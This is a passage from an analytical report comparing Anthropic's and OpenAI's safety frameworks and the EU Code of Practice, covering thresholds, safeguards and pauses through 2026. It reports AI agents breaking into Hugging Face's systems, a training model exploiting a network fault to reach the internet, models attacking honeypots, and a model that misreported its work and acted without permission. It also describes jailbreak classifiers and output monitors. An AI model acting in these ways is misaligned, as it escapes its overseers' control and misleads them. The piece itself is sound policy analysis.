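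Anthropic was able to follow this rule in May 2025 because it had prepared. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but that Anthropic had started work on the standard because it thought one of its next models might. When Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic could release it with extra protection instead of halting, so the episode did not show whether the company would have stopped if the safeguards had not been ready.

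The deployment measures focus on universal jailbreaks, techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic uses classifiers, models trained to recognise dangerous content, to block such exchanges as they happen, and more powerful classifiers to check for jailbreak attempts afterwards. It exempts some users from these blocks. In its 2024 plans for such exemptions, Anthropic said it would consider whether the user was trustworthy and the work beneficial.

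Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic limited outbound traffic from its systems to protect the model's weights. A large model's weights contain a lot of data, so slowing outbound traffic makes them take longer to steal and the thief easier to catch. In 2024, Anthropic also planned to require more than one person to authorise access to the weights and to use fake weights as bait for intruders.

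Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, including a skilled employee with no link to any state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been, since insiders are very hard to stop, but the company changed its own requirement shortly before it had to meet it.

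Anthropic published the policy and its changelog, an announcement explaining why it acted, and a report on how it implemented both halves of the standard. Outsiders can use these documents to check whether the company followed its rule, but not whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the protection.

### A threshold that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out

The same approach was harder to apply to AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic had split its threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) into two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the main risks from the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explains how the company has reduced them.

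On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was close to what the threshold required, although Anthropic maintained that no model had crossed it. Publishing the report was a reasonable way to handle the doubt, but it was an undemanding obligation. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy.

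### Version 3.0 and the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, kept capability thresholds but dropped the company's promise to stop when it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its competitors continued. The policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported the same month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

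This condition is not met when a pause would be most useful, because companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners in a close race, where nobody has a significant lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If all of them adopted Anthropic's condition, quite possibly none would ever have to pause. The reasoning is close to that of a marginal-risk clause, under which a developer relaxes a requirement because comparable models already pose the risk.

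The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic holds itself accountable for its own plans mainly through two kinds of document.

The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, many with target dates. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reports that it built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October. This is real progress, and the goal was specific enough that a failure would have been clear. But unlike the old pledge, the goal had a date and no condition,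 so it would not have required Anthropic to hold back a model if the company had missed it.

The second is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic estimates the combined risk from all its deployed models. This fills a gap in the original design, since a capability test on one model does not measure the combined risk from several. Outside experts review some of these reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, and reviewers have needed its approval.

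Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI makes the stronger argument that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure can do harm while it stands, because a government that expects companies to stop voluntarily has less reason to require them to. GovAI adds that the net effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react.

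Critics think Anthropic removed the part that made the policy worth having, its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin included their removal in version 3.0 in a list of complaints against the company. He also objected that Anthropic has written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on internal use of its models. Amodei replied with a list of steps Anthropic had taken, including very strict filtering of biology requests and a delay to Mythos, a more capable line of models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post on the exchange, accepts that these steps cost the company a lot.

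But past sacrifices don't answer Calvin's point about commitments, because a company can make ten good choices and still be free to make a bad one when the stakes are higher. Anthropic's ability to amend the policy doesn't answer it either, since a promise that a company may later amend differs from one that depends on its competitors. If Anthropic meant to stop only when it was ahead, it could have written that in the 2023 version. Anyone who read that version could reasonably have expected the company to stop even if others did not.

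Anthropic explains its revisions on its policy page, and California law now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes. The main revisions since early 2025 are:

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a CBRN threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits the AI R&D threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
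| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pause pledge and adds Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI R&D threshold and confirms that Anthropic may pause when it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July and kept the appendix on competitors. The thresholds have also changed, as the table shows. The clarification about pausing in version 3.1 is accurate but adds little, since any company may pause its own work.

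### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic applies its current thresholds in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

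In practice, the company responds to CB-1 by controlling who can use the model's knowledge of biology. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's 9 November announcement of the next version, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and that an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead.

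That is a heavy restriction on a widely sold product, and most of the people it stops are presumably ordinary scientists and students. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and says the safeguards are just as robust. The lower number alone can't confirm this, because a classifier blocks less whether it has become more accurate or more lenient.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, although it held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". It had reached the same judgement about Mythos 5 in June, while warning in the system card that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had applied the next standard because it was uncertain whether a model was far enough below a threshold.

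Anthropic revised the definition of the novel-weapons threshold two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 card. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about, and the timing doesn't prove that the wording became more lenient. Still, this was the second time the company had changed a definition shortly before a decision that depended on it. Anthropic does list its threshold changes publicly, near the start of its August *Risk Report* (2026).

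### Reaching the AI R&D threshold

By November 2026, Anthropic had declared its AI R&D threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the two ways to meet it under the current policy:

- a model could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress.

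For the second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This threshold is unusual because it describes the pace of a whole company's research, so testing a single model cannot show whether Anthropic has reached it.

Anthropic found the first way easy to rule out. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July, it wrote that the model was not close to substituting for its researchers. The second was much closer. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

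On 5 November, METR published two assessments for which Anthropic had given it access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, or nearly two years of baseline progress per year of work. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

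The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's other estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The interval extends well past 2, so this evidence could not rule out that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

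Until April 2026, the threshold could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they overestimated by a factor of five, their gain would have exceeded a doubling. In version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic specified that the doubling referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and said this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

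In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed his section on the subject "We Are Being Gaslit Here". On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading, but a customer who read only the system card would have come away with a different impression from an investor who read the filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

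Acting on a forecast makes sense here because researchers do the work that speeds up AI before its results appear in benchmark scores. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it occurred. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, though withholding the details also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

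### What the threshold now triggers

When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the record for threats from human and AI insiders. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. The more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

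The policy in force in 2025 set a threshold for dramatic acceleration and required safeguards once it was met, and Anthropic had pledged not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate ones. A developer can keep a threshold while changing its promise to stop there, and Anthropic largely did this. It kept measuring its own acceleration, let METR examine private data, and declared the threshold met before it had proof, shortly before its flotation. Securities law gives companies good reasons to disclose such things, so candour was not its only motive. But Anthropic had already removed the pledge, so the declaration no longer committed it to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk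 inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum he recommended. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. It moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work.

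Anthropic is holding back a model until its protections improve, which looks a lot like the old pledge in action. But Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and not prompted by any incident, and Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory progress. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He wants a law that would let regulators block training or release when they judge the risk unacceptable. Such a law would restore a requirement that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February and extend it to competitors.

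## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: the High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical, the top danger level, until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it the same month but limited who could use its strongest hacking abilities.

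OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025 and appears to be still in force. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August 2026, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite. But no new version seems to have come out by early December. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so it apparently handled its first Critical model under a text it had meant to replace by then.

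### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability closely only if tests can measure the capability and it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. Nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Three capabilities currently meet these criteria. The definitions below are shortened.

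| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on such targets given only a broad goal |
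| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A High capability makes existing kinds of attack or accident more likely, while a Critical one opens up a kind that has no precedent.

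OpenAI's High level for biology is close to Anthropic's CB-1, but the companies' thresholds for AI research differ a lot. Anthropic set its threshold at twice the baseline rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires either five times the 2024 rate or a model that is already a superhuman scientist. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier rate, would be well short of five times, even allowing for the different baselines. At High, the only safeguard OpenAI lists for AI research is stronger security.

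Version 1 also covered persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing for it before release and instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use its models. OpenAI argued that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lie with society. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond too, but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interests. It is hard to see why such a model could not cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

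OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, which it studies without setting levels. The list also includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and the ability to undermine safeguards.

### Duties before release and duties during development

A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and OpenAI must keep it suitably secure during development. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

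The second duty exists because some dangers do not depend on a release. A thief can copy the weights, an employee can misuse the model, and the model can do damage from the company's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A safeguard that OpenAI switches on at launch would not have prevented this.

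For High, OpenAI lists the security practices it requires and gives examples of suitable safeguards. It has no such list for Critical. The framework instead requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore writes the standard that ends the halt and decides when that standard is complete. The rule does not require OpenAI to publish it.

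*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about version 2, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Its broader criticism was that OpenAI did not say how confident it must be in its safeguards, which in effect made the framework "not much of a commitment". That seems right about residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. As with Google DeepMind's "acceptable level", the framework defines the capability limit in fair detail but expresses the limit on residual risk only with an adverb.

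### Who decides, and on what record

The procedure for a new model runs as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance, using a version of the model that rarely refuses. They put the results in a **Capabilities Report**.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a "deep dive" first, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
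3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a **Safeguards Report**. It covers the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
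6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports from the company's leadership. The board itself can reverse the decision.

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users often find ways to get more out of a model after release. The advisory group can also consider evidence besides the scores, so it may not conclude that a model has crossed the threshold even if the model scores above a test's cutoff. This is sensible when tests are poor, but it makes the decision depend heavily on the group's judgement.

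The group has little independence despite its important role. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. The person who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable also runs the business that sells the model. The board is the only real internal check, and it intervenes only if it chooses to.

Both reports are internal. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its results for each category and its reasons for deploying, with details of the safeguards if the model is above High. It may redact or summarise any of this. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation.

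OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how it complies with California law and the EU's Code of Practice. This framework uses three tiers for most risks, and its second and third cyber tiers closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also publish material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its reasons, within 30 days, a deadline that the Preparedness Framework doesn't have.

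This second document starts from a much lower level of harm, an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also brings manipulation back as a risk, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and defines no tiers for it. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

### The cyber category, from High to Critical

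OpenAI prepared for the High level in cybersecurity before any model had clearly reached it. In December 2025, Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that the company was already assuming its new models could reach that level. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High to be cautious.

That decision triggered three duties: strong security for the model, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI. The system card OpenAI published with the model is the public record of how it met them. A legal complaint has since disputed whether the company followed its framework.

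OpenAI later described this precaution as a practice. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Using the earlier symbols, where *C₂* is the highest capability consistent with the tests, the duties begin when:

- *C₂* ≥ *c\**.

This is Anthropic's 2025 rule without the extra distance *m*. A model that tests slightly below the threshold would therefore have triggered Anthropic's duty but does not trigger OpenAI's. If the tests leave it unclear which side of the threshold the model is on, Anthropic and OpenAI would both act, but Amazon would not.

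On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the framework, a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical needs additional safeguards during development. The company introduced stricter security, including isolated test environments and restricted network access, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

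According to the 7 August announcement, OpenAI paused the work that failed its new requirements and continued the work that met them. But if "cannot rule out" counts as crossing the threshold, the framework required OpenAI to halt all further development until it had specified a Critical standard. The new requirements may have been that standard, but OpenAI did not say so, and an outsider cannot tell whether the company satisfied the halt rule or replaced it with a milder one.

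On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in its post on pacing that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run and many other Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI had also built a monitoring system that checks every piece of text a model generates and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

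That substantial expense is evidence that OpenAI took the duty seriously, but the threshold was not its only cause. The company later explained that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so it is hard to say how much the Critical level alone would have slowed OpenAI down.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

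**1 September.** OpenAI named Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a newer test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at High, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
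- In expert-led tests on a hardened browser, Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.
- On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is strong evidence that the first part of the Critical definition is met, although the definition requires "many" systems and the published examples cover only a few. Given that doubt, OpenAI chose more safeguards.

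At this point the framework required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk both during development and before release. OpenAI considered both attackers using the model and the model acting without authorisation. To counter attackers, it trained Astra to refuse forbidden cyber requests more reliably. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past this layer, so OpenAI adds classifiers, closer monitoring of risky accounts and limits on access. It initially opened advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers, with more defenders to follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

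OpenAI guarded against unauthorised actions with alignment training and with monitors that can stop a task. It tested the training with "honeypots", very hard tasks that tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model could also score zero because it recognised the honeypots, and OpenAI lists sandbagging as a subject for further research.

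Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that these safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted this drawback at launch to reduce the chance of misuse.

The public evidence that OpenAI met its duties is *Path to Astra* and the system card the company promised to publish at launch. They explain what OpenAI tested and why it was satisfied. They cannot show that Astra met a published Critical standard, because the framework still had none.

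### GPT-6.1 Astra: a stop without a level

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, though the model had not crossed any new threshold. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

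The High and Critical levels are defined by what a model can do, so they don't cover this kind of change. A model can become less honest without becoming any better at hacking. The framework does treat alignment as a safeguard. OpenAI may argue that a highly capable model is safe because it reliably follows instructions, and that argument is weaker if the model exceeds its instructions. The advisory group could therefore have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of its Safeguards Report. But in the remarks Mowshowitz quotes, neither Jain nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision that way. Altman called it part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

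OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, which it made while Anthropic had a very strong rival model on the market. The decision also shows that a company can stop for good reasons that its framework does not contain. But OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor and had no published limit on deception, so it has not committed to making the same choice if a future model is slightly less honest and much more profitable.

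Another pause had come a few days before, after a model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

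On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists some of the proposed contents, including tamper-proof records of what agents do and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Developers would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. That last proposal would apply an if-then rule to something other than dangerous knowledge or skill. The proposals are so far guidelines that cover only one stage of training, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration.

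By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before it could go to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the advisory group "may" review these decisions, a weaker role than its fixed one in the Preparedness Framework. But outsiders will see more of the process. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

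### What happens when a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework also has a marginal-risk clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet these conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
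- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Other developers make allowance for rivals at different points in their rules, and some of them do so without a separate clause.

| Developer | What a rival's model can change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires once its own model has crossed a threshold |
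| Meta | Whether its own model counts as critical, because the model must "uniquely" enable a catastrophe |
| Amazon | Whether its own model crosses the CBRN threshold, if "existing tools" include rival models |
| Anthropic | Whether it would pause, since it no longer promises to do so without a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing at its CBRN threshold, because the baseline excludes generative AI |

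OpenAI's version has some advantages over Meta's and Amazon's. Its biological High level uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, so a rival's release does not make OpenAI's model count as less dangerous. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards, it must announce that it is doing so and still record the model as High.

A rival's carelessness could also affect how much protection OpenAI considers enough without the company invoking the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework does not require a public statement when this factor changes the decision.

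The argument for such clauses is that restraint by one developer may not lower the total risk. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and a rival's equally capable model will help all of them. If OpenAI blocks all 100 and 95 switch to the rival, OpenAI's safeguards have stopped five. The same safeguards may have blocked thousands of security researchers who wanted to fix the flaws those attackers would exploit. OpenAI may also lose customers to the less careful developer, leaving it with less money and influence to improve safety elsewhere.

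This argument is reasonable for one decision by one company, but it works badly as a policy for a whole industry. Suppose three developers block 99% of dangerous requests and a fourth releases a comparable model that blocks 80%. If the first three have clauses like OpenAI's and conclude that the extra risk is small, each could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the fourth. If a fifth developer then releases a model that blocks 60%, the others could drop to 65%. The least careful developer would set the standard for all of them without anyone breaking a rule.

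The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company applies it only to its own change. Several changes that are each too small to matter can together increase risk significantly. They are also hard to reverse, because if the fourth developer later fixes its model or a court orders it to withdraw the product, attackers who would have had no alternative can now try three other models.

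The clause also assumes that the rival's model is a substitute for OpenAI's. One model may be better at finding flaws and another at exploiting them, so access to both could be more useful to attackers than access to either alone. OpenAI would also need to know a lot about a competitor's private safeguards to confirm that its own are stronger. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would also have to justify the remaining risk to the AI Office.

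In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on the model's own safeguards, not on this argument. Its leaders have since proposed a different answer to careless competitors. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

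They argue that common standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. That would remove much of the participating companies' reason for having marginal-risk clauses. But a clause like OpenAI's is meant for cases where another developer doesn't take precautions, so one capable developer outside the agreement would be enough to restore the argument for it.

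## The EU Code of Practice: risk tiers that must be stated and justified

The European Union's AI Act binds every company that places a sufficiently advanced general-purpose model on the EU market, whereas an agreement among developers, like the one Altman and Brockman want, would bind only the companies that joined it. The Act requires the companies it covers to assess and mitigate severe risks, but doesn't specify how much risk is unacceptable. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, each developer sets its own limits, compares its models with them and justifies the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

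### The law behind the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their infrastructure. A systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security.

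Whether these duties apply to a company depends largely on a compute threshold. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In their statement introducing the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to fix this.

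Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which give companies one way to show that they comply. The Commission published the code for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert, found it adequate under that article. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the rules for systemic risk as ten commitments, most of them made up of several numbered measures.

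Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can withdraw at any time but would still have its duties under Article 55. It would then have to show compliance by other means, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's, so the Code is a point of comparison even for companies that reject it.

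The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Article 55 grants a "presumption of conformity" only to companies that follow a harmonised European standard, although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories would benefit from one. Companies can rely on a code until such a standard exists. A signatory could therefore follow every measure in the Code and still have to answer the Commission's doubts about whether it meets the Act. For signatories, the Commission will concentrate on whether they follow the Code and will probably ask them for less information.

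The duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

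### What goes into the framework

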